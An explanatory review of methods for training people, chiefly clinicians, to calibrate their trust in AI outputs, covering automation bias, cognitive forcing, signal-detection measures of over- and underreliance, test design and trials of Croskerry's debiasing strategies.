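# Training people to keep well-calibrated trust in AI outputs: cognitive forcing, metacognitive training, what-if exercises and simulation

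## What calibrated trust is, and how training might produce it

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand, so that a person accepts its correct outputs and catches its wrong ones. Engineers and psychologists studied calibrated trust in autopilots and factory controllers decades before chatbots existed, but more occupations need it now. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs, as the last check before those outputs reach the patient.

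Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of that filter failing. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with atypical chest pain and subtle changes on the electrocardiogram (ECG). For quick help, the doctor types the symptoms into a general-purpose large language model (LLM). The model returns a broad list of possible diagnoses, with muscular pain and anxiety at the top because those patterns are frequent in its training data. The doctor anchors on the list and delays ordering a troponin blood test, which detects heart muscle damage. The patient is having a heart attack, and the diagnosis comes late.

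*Artificial Intelligence*, a clinical vignette from January 2024, describes a similar real case involving treatment advice for a patient on blood thinners. Nobody had told the LLM that the dose was preventive, so it cited studies of patients on the higher, therapeutic dose. The treating team concluded that the current treatment should continue, and nobody caught the mistake until a team of consultants noticed the dose. An answer like that reads as smoothly as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

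### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means whether the person accepts, checks, changes or rejects an output.

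Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a chain from social psychology. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little. A course can therefore change how people feel about AI without changing how they use it, and a trust questionnaire would not detect this.

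Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, as the junior doctor did, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Older engineering papers call roughly the same two errors misuse and disuse. Under the definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, avoiding both requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. The second ability is easy to overlook. A doctor may suspect that a suggestion is wrong but follow it anyway because disagreeing is risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported research suggesting that doctors who reject AI advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Practice in spotting errors does not reduce that pressure.

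### Why "trust it less" is the wrong goal

General suspicion of an AI, the natural lesson of a story like the chest-pain case, can lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the staff accept every answer, including the ten wrong ones. A course then makes them warier, and they reject one answer in five without getting any better at telling which are wrong. On average, they will reject two wrong answers and eighteen right ones. Overreliance falls from ten cases to eight, but underreliance rises from none to eighteen. A trainer who tested the staff only on wrong answers would see an improvement and call the course a success.

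The eighteen rejections lose the staff some time if they then reach the right answer unaided, and harm patients if they don't. Lee and See begin their review with failures caused by too much trust and by too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of having them. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and lesser trust would be an equally poor aim.

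On their account, appropriate trust depends on calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is how closely a person's level of trust matches the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an AI is excellent on rashes and poor on chest pain, and a doctor trusts it about equally on both, her trust has poor resolution. Functional specificity means that a person's trust attaches to a particular function or mode of the system instead of the whole product. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when the capability changes, whether because of the situation or the system itself.

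Calibration in the narrow sense isn't enough for training. A doctor who correctly believes that a system is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but that belief doesn't help her identify the wrong answers. Calibrated trust in a particular case also includes resolution and specificity. The underlying skill is discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, rather than a general readiness to accept or reject them.

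Discrimination depends on information about the system, and Lee and See name three kinds on which trust can rest: performance (what the system does and how well it has done it so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The junior doctor had none of the three in usable form. The doctor had no record of the model's results on chest pain, had not considered that its ranking might reflect how common a condition is rather than how dangerous it would be to miss, and was using a general-purpose tool for a job that called for a specialised one. Lee and See want operators to learn a system's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour, its intended use and, above all, how particular situations affect its capability. They also tell trainers to take gossip into account, because people judge a system partly by what colleagues say about it.

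With LLMs, this knowledge becomes outdated. Moëll and Sand Aronsson note that capabilities vary over time and that users of chat interfaces often cannot see which version of a model they are using.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The chest-pain case is a commission error. As an example of an omission error, Moëll and Sand Aronsson imagine an intern who reads an LLM's summary of the night's events before morning rounds, skips the nursing notes, and misses a brief drop in a patient's oxygen level that the summary had not marked as important.

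Complacency is checking or monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Lee and See report an argument that operators who look only now and then may be behaving optimally, because they are balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. On that view, even a sensible policy misses some errors, so a single miss does not show that anyone was complacent. To judge that, one would need to know how often the system fails, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss does. Still, people do come to check less than any sensible policy would require, and good systems make this worse. AHRQ warns that when a model rarely errs, clinicians may grow less vigilant over time and fail to catch the few errors that occur. For this reason, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue against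 relying on human vigilance to keep medical AI safe.

A harder objection to training comes from Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They reviewed the empirical work on complacency and automation bias and concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training could still make the errors rarer, even if it cannot eliminate the bias. The review's conclusions also rest on the kinds of training that researchers had tried by 2010, with decision aids much narrower than an LLM. But the older record gives no reason to assume that a course in calibrated trust works, so anyone who sells one has to show that it does.

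### Fast and slow thinking, and where the account runs out

Most training methods in this area draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that relies on mental shortcuts (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind that takes effort (System 2). People make most everyday decisions with System 1, and most of those decisions turn out fine.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that people avoid the effort of weighing each recommendation and its explanation on the merits, although designers who add explanations assume they will make it. Instead, people form a rule of thumb about the whole system, such as "it's usually right", and apply it case after case. They take the explanation as a general sign of competence, whatever it says. If this is correct, better explanations won't help much by themselves, and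 something has to interrupt the shortcut. According to Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, a doctor must then notice that her first impression needs overriding, set it aside, and reason again in search of alternatives.

That picture is useful but a bit too simple, because fast thinking is a large part of expertise, as Buçinca and colleagues themselves say. In emergency medicine, one school holds that fast thinking produces most errors and that slow thinking serves as a check on it. Another holds that the two work together, and doubts that research on diagnosis supports teaching doctors to correct their intuitions by analysis. They disagree mainly about whether wrong diagnoses come mostly from biased reasoning or from missing knowledge. Slow thinking is limited by what a person knows, so a junior doctor who has never learned how an atypical heart attack looks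 may deliberate for ten minutes and still agree with a model that misses it.

Limited attention is another obstacle. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes and is more than a special case of biased decision-making. A doctor with six patients waiting may know how to reason well but not have enough attention left to do it.

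The theory also assumes that all thinking happens inside the person, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) identifies as its current gap. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint of January 2026, propose adding a System 3, artificial cognition outside the brain that can supplement or replace a person's own reasoning. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Whether artificial cognition needs its own system is debatable, since people have always taken answers from colleagues and reference books. Either way, a doctor who asks the model first may have no impression of her own to go back to, and then a method that tells her to question her intuition can't help her.

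### Forcing strategies and forcing functions

Two quite different ways of interrupting the shortcut have almost the same name.

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that people learn to apply to their own thinking to interrupt a known reasoning error. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry set out the idea in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He proposed that clinicians develop such rules through metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, and believed that both trainees and practising doctors could learn the method. In the chest-pain case, a rule might be to exclude a heart problem before accepting a harmless cause.

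A cognitive forcing function is a feature of an interface or workflow that makes a person think before they can accept an AI output. For instance, hospital software might hide the model's suggested diagnoses until the doctor has entered her own. Buçinca and colleagues distinguish forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, from education, which aims to improve future decisions.

Published work does not keep the terms "forcing function" and "forcing strategy" distinct. Croskerry and colleagues (2013) use "forcing functions" for a range of measures. These include removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, which makes a particular fatal mistake impossible, and rules that clinicians consciously apply, which are really strategies. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts checklists as functions, but a checklist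 can be either a screen that blocks the next step or a list that a doctor has memorised. One way to tell the difference is to remove the interface and see whether the behaviour stops, which would mean that a function was producing it.

Only the strategy is meant to carry over when a person moves to another hospital or uses different software. But she has to remember to use it, and errors are most likely when she is tired and busy. A function doesn't depend on her memory, but it can stop working when the vendor redesigns the screen. Months of working with a function might build a lasting habit, but that claim needs separate evidence.

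### Three meanings of "lasting"

Suppose the junior doctor takes a course and afterwards handles AI suggestions on chest pain well. Saying that the effect lasts can mean any of three things.

Retention is how much of the habit remains after a delay, such as whether she still does it six months later. Transfer is whether the habit carries over to a different task, such as checking an AI-written discharge summary, or to a kind of error that the course never covered. The habit may also continue after the prompt is removed, so that she still forms her own view first when no screen requires it.

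None of these implies the others. A habit can last for years in chest pain cases without carrying over to discharge summaries, and staff may learn nothing from a well-designed screen that keeps the whole department careful while it is switched on.

A change in the AI system complicates all three, because the right amount of trust changes with it. A doctor who learned last year that a model reads ECGs badly, and who remembers that lesson perfectly, will rely too little on this year's version if it reads them well. Her way of working out how much to trust a system should last, while her level of trust should change with the system. Keeping up that skill probably takes maintenance. Croskerry and colleagues describe the correction of biased thinking as a series of stages, from not knowing about the bias to maintaining the change, and they list as an open question what maintenance people will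 need and for how long.

Five methods are meant to produce effects of this kind. Four of them train the person, while the fifth, cognitive forcing, mainly changes the interface so that people think before accepting an answer.

- Teaching about reasoning pitfalls gives people names and examples for errors such as anchoring, along with forcing strategies to interrupt them.
- Making people think before they accept an AI answer builds the interruption into the interface or workflow.
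- Metacognitive training has people monitor their own reliance, comparing how confident they were, and what they accepted or rejected, with how the cases turned out.
- What-if exercises ask what would change, in the case or in the judgment, if some fact were different or the AI were wrong.
- Simulation lets people practise with an AI that fails, using planted errors, which are wrong outputs that the trainer has inserted on purpose.

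## Measuring reliance before, after and long after training

To find out whether these methods worked, a trainer has to give people AI outputs the trainer already knows to be right or wrong, and record what people do with them. This takes more planning than a feedback form, mainly because it must be hard to score well without good judgment.

### Building the test

The trainer starts with cases whose answers are known, such as scans where a biopsy later confirmed the diagnosis, and pairs each with an AI output. Some outputs are right and some are wrong. The system's real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

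*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

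The AI's first answers in a test need to be correct, because an early mistake makes people wary. The error rate is a compromise between realism and test length. If a deployed system errs in one case out of fifty, a realistic test would need a thousand cases to contain twenty errors, so experimenters make the AI err much more often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used AI assistants that were right 71% and 64% of the time, over sequences of 30 problems. People who see errors that often probably check more carefully than they would at work, so the overreliance rate in a test is a poor predictor of the rate on a hospital ward. The comparison between trained and untrained people is more reliable, because both groups see the same mix of correct and incorrect answers.

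Where possible, each person records their own answer before seeing the AI's, then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, the trainer cannot tell whether someone adopted the AI's answer or had already reached it. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. However, asking people to answer before they see the AI's output is itself a cognitive forcing function, so it may make an untrained group more careful than usual and hide part of the course's benefit.

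Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, avoided this problem by using two sessions. Participants first classified a set of images alone. In the laboratory versions, they returned one to ten days later and classified the same images with advice from a mock-up AI. A trainer who can't run two sessions could ask for a first answer on a random half of the cases and check whether people behave differently on the other half.

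Everyone takes one test before the course, one right after it and one after a delay, with new cases of similar difficulty each time. Researchers randomly assign people to take the course or to join a control group that takes only the tests, because people may get better at spotting planted errors just from seeing a few. Varying the order of the case sets between people keeps a harder set from being mistaken for forgetting. Nobody should learn which outputs were wrong until after the last test.

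### The two error rates, d′ and c

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs in the test that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Both rates are needed to distinguish good judgment from a general habit of accepting or rejecting outputs.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise, does separate them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Let H be the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

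d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is zero when someone accepts wrong outputs as readily as right ones, and it grows as the share of right outputs they accept rises above the share of wrong ones. The second, c, is the response criterion, which measures a person's general leaning towards accepting outputs (negative c) or rejecting them (positive c).

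In an invented test with 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, a person accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones before training. The acceptance rate is therefore 0.95 for right outputs (H) and 0.70 for wrong ones (F). The corresponding z values are 1.64 and 0.52, and the difference between them, d′, is 1.12.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ | c |
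|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 14 | 70% | 5% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| After course A | 74 | 6 | 30% | 7.5% | 1.96 | −0.46 |
| After course B | 56 | 6 | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Both courses cut overreliance from 70% to 30%, but only course A made people much better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Course B barely changed that ability and only made people's criterion for accepting an answer stricter. It taught them to distrust answers in general, so they rejected 24 right answers instead of 4.

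Course B is still better than no training if accepting a wrong output does more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true in a hospital. If the ratio is k, the total harm is 14k + 4 before training and 6k + 24 after course B. After course A it is 6k + 6, which is lower than after course B whatever k is. We can't assume that a simple warning would have the same effect as course B. In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

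There is also no single correct value of c. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out how accuracy depends on both d′ and c. A tendency to accept the AI's advice raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can lower it when the person is more accurate. Trainers should therefore aim to raise d′, and set the target for c based on the AI's error rate and how serious each kind of mistake is.

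The formulas don't work if someone accepts every right output or rejects every wrong one, because z of 1 or 0 is infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, is to add 0.5 to everyone's count of outputs accepted and 1 to their count of outputs shown. A person who accepts all 80 right outputs then gets an H of 80.5/81 and a z of about 2.5.

Every test needs both correct and incorrect AI outputs, because d′ cannot be computed without both. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Cabitza and Vicente's study of 289 medical students. The students practised with different kinds of AI support and later diagnosed cases alone. In the 30 cases meant to test whether they had learned a hidden diagnostic sign, the correct answer was always "positive". A student could do well by noticing the sign or just by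 saying "positive" more often. A reliance test that contains only planted errors has the same flaw. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported an overreliance rate but only 8 reported an underreliance rate.

### What to divide by

Published rates of overreliance are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. The person who accepted 14 of the 20 wrong outputs before training has a rate of 70% if we count all wrong outputs. Suppose her own first answer was right in ten of those 20 cases, and she gave it up in five. In the other ten she had made the same mistake as the AI, and she stuck to it in nine. If we count only the wrong outputs that contradicted her first answer, her rate is five out of ten, or 50%. If her first answer was right in 70 of the 100 cases overall, we could also say that the AI misled her in five of those 70, or 7%.

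All three calculations have counterparts in the literature. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their studies, counts every wrong output. *Adjust for Trust* counts only disagreements. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. This is far below the radiologists' results, partly because the denominators differ.

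*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start, which is the argument for counting only disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues built two popular measures on this idea. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies in the review take this approach.

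However, a mistake that the doctor and the AI share harms the patient just as much, and training in checking should reduce those mistakes too. It makes sense to record first answers and report results both for all wrong outputs, to show how many errors get through, and for disagreements, to show whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

The choice can reverse which way people appear to lean. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. For these pooled figures, the formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which describes people who are bad at telling good advice from bad and mostly stick to their own view.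 This leaning differs so much from the one in the worked example partly because the figures leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed, about two thirds of the total.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting every accepted AI error as overreliance ignores what the person could have known. If the evidence on the screen made the AI's answer 90% likely to be right and the person's own answer 60% likely, following the AI was the better choice, even if the AI turned out to be wrong. They therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and always picks the one more likely to be right.

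A real person falls short of that ideal in two ways. She may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She may also follow it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss and measure by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best occasions. Course A would mainly reduce discrimination loss, while course B could change only reliance loss. The framework is fairer than a plain error count, and it measures losses in units of payoff, so trivial mistakes count for little. But it requires good estimates of how likely the person and the AI are to be right on each sort of case, which an in-house trainer will rarely have. For most courses, d′ and c are a rough but practical substitute.

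### How many wrong outputs a test needs

Suppose that a manager wants to know one doctor's overreliance rate, that the true rate is about 30%, and that the manager would accept a margin of ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of wrong outputs is

n = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 81

If one output in five is wrong, the doctor has to work through about 405 cases, which hardly any employer will pay for. With the 20 wrong outputs in the worked example, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a doctor who accepts six of them might have a true rate of accepting wrong outputs anywhere from 10% to 50%. If such a test had a pass mark for individual staff, whether someone passed would depend mostly on luck.

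Trainers have to pool results across people instead. Thirty people who judge 20 wrong outputs each produce 600 judgments, which would give a margin of about four points if the judgments were independent. They aren't, because a careless person tends to be careless repeatedly. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments, the 600 provide only as much information as about 207 independent ones, and the margin grows to about six points. The margin for the difference between a trained group and a control group of the same size is about nine points. Such a study could clearly detect a fall from 70% to 30%, but not a fall of five points. Some published analyses skip this correction. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues criticise one whose significance tests treated all answers as independent, although each student had given many.

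A single wrong output may also fool nearly everyone or no one, so a few dozen varied errors are more useful than the same five shown to more people. Peters and Scharlau handled sparse data with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates d′ and c for all participants together and pulls extreme individual values towards the group's.

### Beyond accept and reject

An error count shows whether someone caught a wrong output, but not whether they checked the evidence or made a lucky guess. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, measured checking directly in AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They used a verification score, which measured what share of the information needed to check a diagnosis the operator had opened.

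To compute the score, the trainer lists in advance the items a person should look at to check each case adequately. The software logs which of those items the person opens between seeing the output and deciding, and the trainer divides the number opened by the number listed. If checking a suggestion about chest pain requires looking at the ECG trace, the troponin result, the medication list and the nursing notes, a doctor who opens two of the four scores 0.5. Scores range from 0 (no checking) to 1 (a complete check). Cases where the output is right also produce a score, which eases the shortage of data.

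However, people can open the information they need to check an output and still miss the error. In AutoCAMS, one in five of the participants who followed a false diagnosis had opened everything needed to prove it wrong. Evaluators should therefore report a verification score alongside the error rates, never in place of them. They should also look at which outputs people check most closely, since someone who checks everything to the same depth may not know which outputs are risky.

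Measuring omission errors requires separate test cases in which something is wrong but the AI gives no warning. The trainer counts how many of these problems people miss. Bahner and colleagues also measured how closely operators kept watching while the system reported no fault, by counting how many pieces of information they called up per minute.

Many outputs can't be judged with a plain yes or no. For numbers, such as a dose, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and the person's first answer. A doctor who first says 40 milligrams, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies it as the one common measure that extends to such estimates. It doesn't show whether the person was right to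 move, so the trainer still has to compare cases where the AI's figure was right with cases where it was wrong. With a page of text from an LLM, it is practical to measure reliance claim by claim, so a summary with nine true statements and one false one gives ten chances to accept or reject.

Reliance is harder still to measure with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. The person supervising an agent has to decide what access to grant, when to stop it and whether to believe its report that the work is done. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring competent use of generative AI and found no validated test for individuals that covers all of these decisions.

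### Why a questionnaire cannot replace the test

Most studies that measure trust rely on questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only six used a calibration measure that compared trust or reliance with correctness. Twenty-eight of the 57 reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI. Strong and colleagues warn against treating such a rise as evidence of calibrated reliance.

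Stated trust and actual reliance can differ widely. Peters and Scharlau's mock-up AI gave much worse advice during one phase of the experiment, yet participants afterwards reported more trust in it and less distrust. Their ratings didn't differ between the sceptical and neutral instructions, although their performance did. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily because asking a machine is socially easier than asking an expert. This pattern is familiar, but interviews can't show how common it is. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on conversational AI, trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, and it did so weakly (standardised coefficient 0.21).

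Asking people how skilled they are works no better. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a knowledge test, and found a correlation of about 0.06, with a confidence interval that includes zero. All three studies come from one research programme, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its reported statistics, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the result doesn't support using self-ratings in place of a test. A knowledge test doesn't measure reliance either, since a person can know a lot about AI and still rely on it poorly.

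Course satisfaction is an even less direct measure of behaviour. Graduates of course B could sincerely give it top marks because they feel, correctly, that they have become more careful, even though they are no better at telling which answers need care.

### The delayed test

Retention is the gain over the control group at the delayed test, divided by the gain over the control group at the immediate test:

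retention = (trained − control, after the delay) / (trained − control, straight after the course)

Suppose that the trained group has a d′ of 1.96 straight after the course and the control group 1.16, a gain of 0.80. Six months later the trained group is at 1.70 and the control group at 1.30, a gain of 0.40, so retention is 50%. The trained group's own score fell by only 0.26. The remaining 0.14 of the drop comes from the control group, who improved, perhaps through six months of daily work with the AI. Retention of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the trained staff forgot half of what they learned. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, a gap between two groups can shrink because either group changed. Every report of retention should therefore include all four scores.

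The retention ratio is also unstable when the immediate gain is small. If a course raised d′ by 0.05, ordinary noise could produce a meaningless retention figure such as 300% or −200%. In that case, the trainer should report that there was no effect to retain.

Taking the immediate test is practice and may help people remember what they learned. A trainer with enough participants can leave some of them out of the immediate test and see whether they do worse on the delayed one. The delay should match how long the training is claimed to work. If staff will take the course once a year, the most important test is the one just before they repeat it. Losing participants is also a problem, because those who return for a voluntary test after six months are likely to be the conscientious ones.

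If the course used an interface that made people think before relying on the AI's answer, the delayed test has to run without it. Otherwise, the results will partly reflect the interface's effect rather than what people learned. The test also needs a separately scored block of unpractised cases to measure transfer. Averaging that score with the score on familiar cases would hide a failure to transfer.

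Another block can present a changed version of the AI. The trainer tells both groups how the new version performs and then shows them outputs with the new pattern of errors. If the new version is better, people with calibrated trust should accept more outputs than before, so c should fall while d′ stays steady.

All of these tests have the weakness that participants know they are being tested. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a workplace alternative in which the organisation deliberately worsens some of the real system's outputs, by editing them or by giving the model hidden instructions, and watches whether a user follows advice on a problem that she would have solved better alone. Somebody has to intercept the bad output before it reaches a patient or customer, which limits how many drills an organisation can safely run. An organisation can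 learn very little about any individual from a few drills, so these results also need to be pooled across people.

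## Teaching people about reasoning pitfalls

A course on reasoning pitfalls teaches people how judgment tends to go wrong and gives them rules for catching their own mistakes. It needs no special software, and a session can take an hour or two. Medical schools were testing such courses about a decade before doctors had LLMs, so much of the evidence concerns doctors' own first impressions. Only some recent studies concern answers from a machine.

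### What a course contains

The teacher starts by naming a few errors. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one meets. Confirmation bias is seeking and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Premature closure is ending the search as soon as a plausible answer turns up. Automation bias can combine all three. A doctor who sees a model's diagnosis before examining the patient may anchor on it, read the chart for findings that fit, and stop after finding a few.

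General courses on clinical reasoning use a somewhat different list of biases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes a list by Choi and colleagues that starts with anchoring and confirmation bias and adds three more. Availability bias is judging a diagnosis likely because similar cases come easily to mind. Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common a condition is, and representativeness bias is relying on how closely a case resembles the typical picture.

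Definitions alone are dry, so teachers also use cases. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, describe a 40-minute session that combined a scripted explanation of biases with a group exercise called Carter Racing, a business case adapted from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a course on AI, the case of the patient on blood thinners, whose preventive dose the LLM had no information about, would serve the same purpose.

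The course also needs to teach a rule for what to do when the pitfall is likely. Otherwise a student who can define anchoring still has to work out on the spot how to resist it.

### Croskerry's method, step by step

Croskerry's cognitive forcing strategies supply such rules. Suppose that a patient comes in with an injured hand. The X-ray shows an obvious fracture of a metacarpal, one of the bones in the palm. It also shows a dislocation at the end of a finger, which is easy to overlook once the fracture has explained the pain. The method would work like this:

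1. Well before she meets this patient, the doctor learns the pitfall by name. It is search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which people stop searching when they have found something obvious.
2. She learns where it tends to occur, such as in X-rays after an injury, and attaches a rule to it: after finding one abnormality, look for a second.
3. At work she monitors her own thinking, so that she notices when she is about to move on.
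4. She takes that moment as her cue and goes over the rest of the film, joint by joint.
5. She adds the dislocation to her diagnosis or, if the rest of the film is normal, stops there.

*Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* distinguishes universal, generic and specific strategies. For the injured hand, a universal rule might be to ask "what else could this be?" about every patient, a generic rule to look for a second abnormality on any scan that shows a first, and a specific rule to check every finger joint when a metacarpal is broken. A summary of the paper in UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of short teaching notes, mentions another classic trap, mistaking a head injury for drunkenness. A specific rule there would be to exclude bleeding inside the skull before blaming alcohol for a patient's confusion.

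A specific rule has a clear cue but covers only one situation. A universal rule covers every situation, including AI outputs, but nothing in particular reminds the doctor to use it, and if she used it every time she wouldn't have time to see all her patients.

Croskerry hoped the method would "inoculate" clinicians against diagnostic errors. Ten years later, Croskerry and colleagues were more cautious, calling debiasing "an inexact science" in their 2013 review. They recommended ruling out the worst-case scenario as a simple and useful strategy, but could list no published examples of it.

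### Tests on medical students and doctors

The emergency physician Jonathan Sherbino and his colleagues at McMaster University in Canada first tested the method in an exploratory study, *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error* (Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, 2011). They trained 56 senior medical students and gave them six test cases, some similar to the teaching cases and some new. They tested 47 students immediately and nine after two weeks, and concluded that the students applied and retained the strategies poorly. However, nine people are far too few to measure retention, and the study had no adequate control group.

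In the larger study, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 final-year students a 90-minute seminar in groups of about 15. An experienced emergency physician taught them about search satisficing and availability bias. The students practised on cases by themselves, got feedback as a group, and suggested other situations where the same errors could arise. A control group of 46 students had the 90 minutes for private study.

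More than three weeks later, both groups took a computer-based exam with six relevant cases hidden among its 48 questions. Two cases had a second diagnosis, including the hand with a fracture and a dislocation. Two more looked similar but had no second diagnosis, to catch students who had learned to search too much. In the last two, a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, such as pneumonia in a patient who had a lung abscess.

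| | Trained students | Control students |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Identified it correctly, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The third row is the most informative because both groups proposed a second diagnosis more often when there was none than when there was one. The students were willing to keep looking, but they couldn't tell a real second finding from an imaginary one, and telling them to look again doesn't teach them to recognize a dislocated finger on an X-ray.

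Sherbino and colleagues assigned whole rotations of students to the two groups without randomising, and a curriculum change cut short recruitment of the control group. In the cases with no second diagnosis, 76.5% of the trained students got the main diagnosis right, against 55% of the controls. The course could have caused that gap, or it could reflect a difference between students from different year groups. With so few students, the study had only an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a gain of five or ten.

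Forgetting probably doesn't explain the result, since the 2011 study also found no effect right after the training. Sherbino and colleagues suggest instead that students have too little experience to make the fast, intuitive judgments that forcing strategies are supposed to correct. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more.

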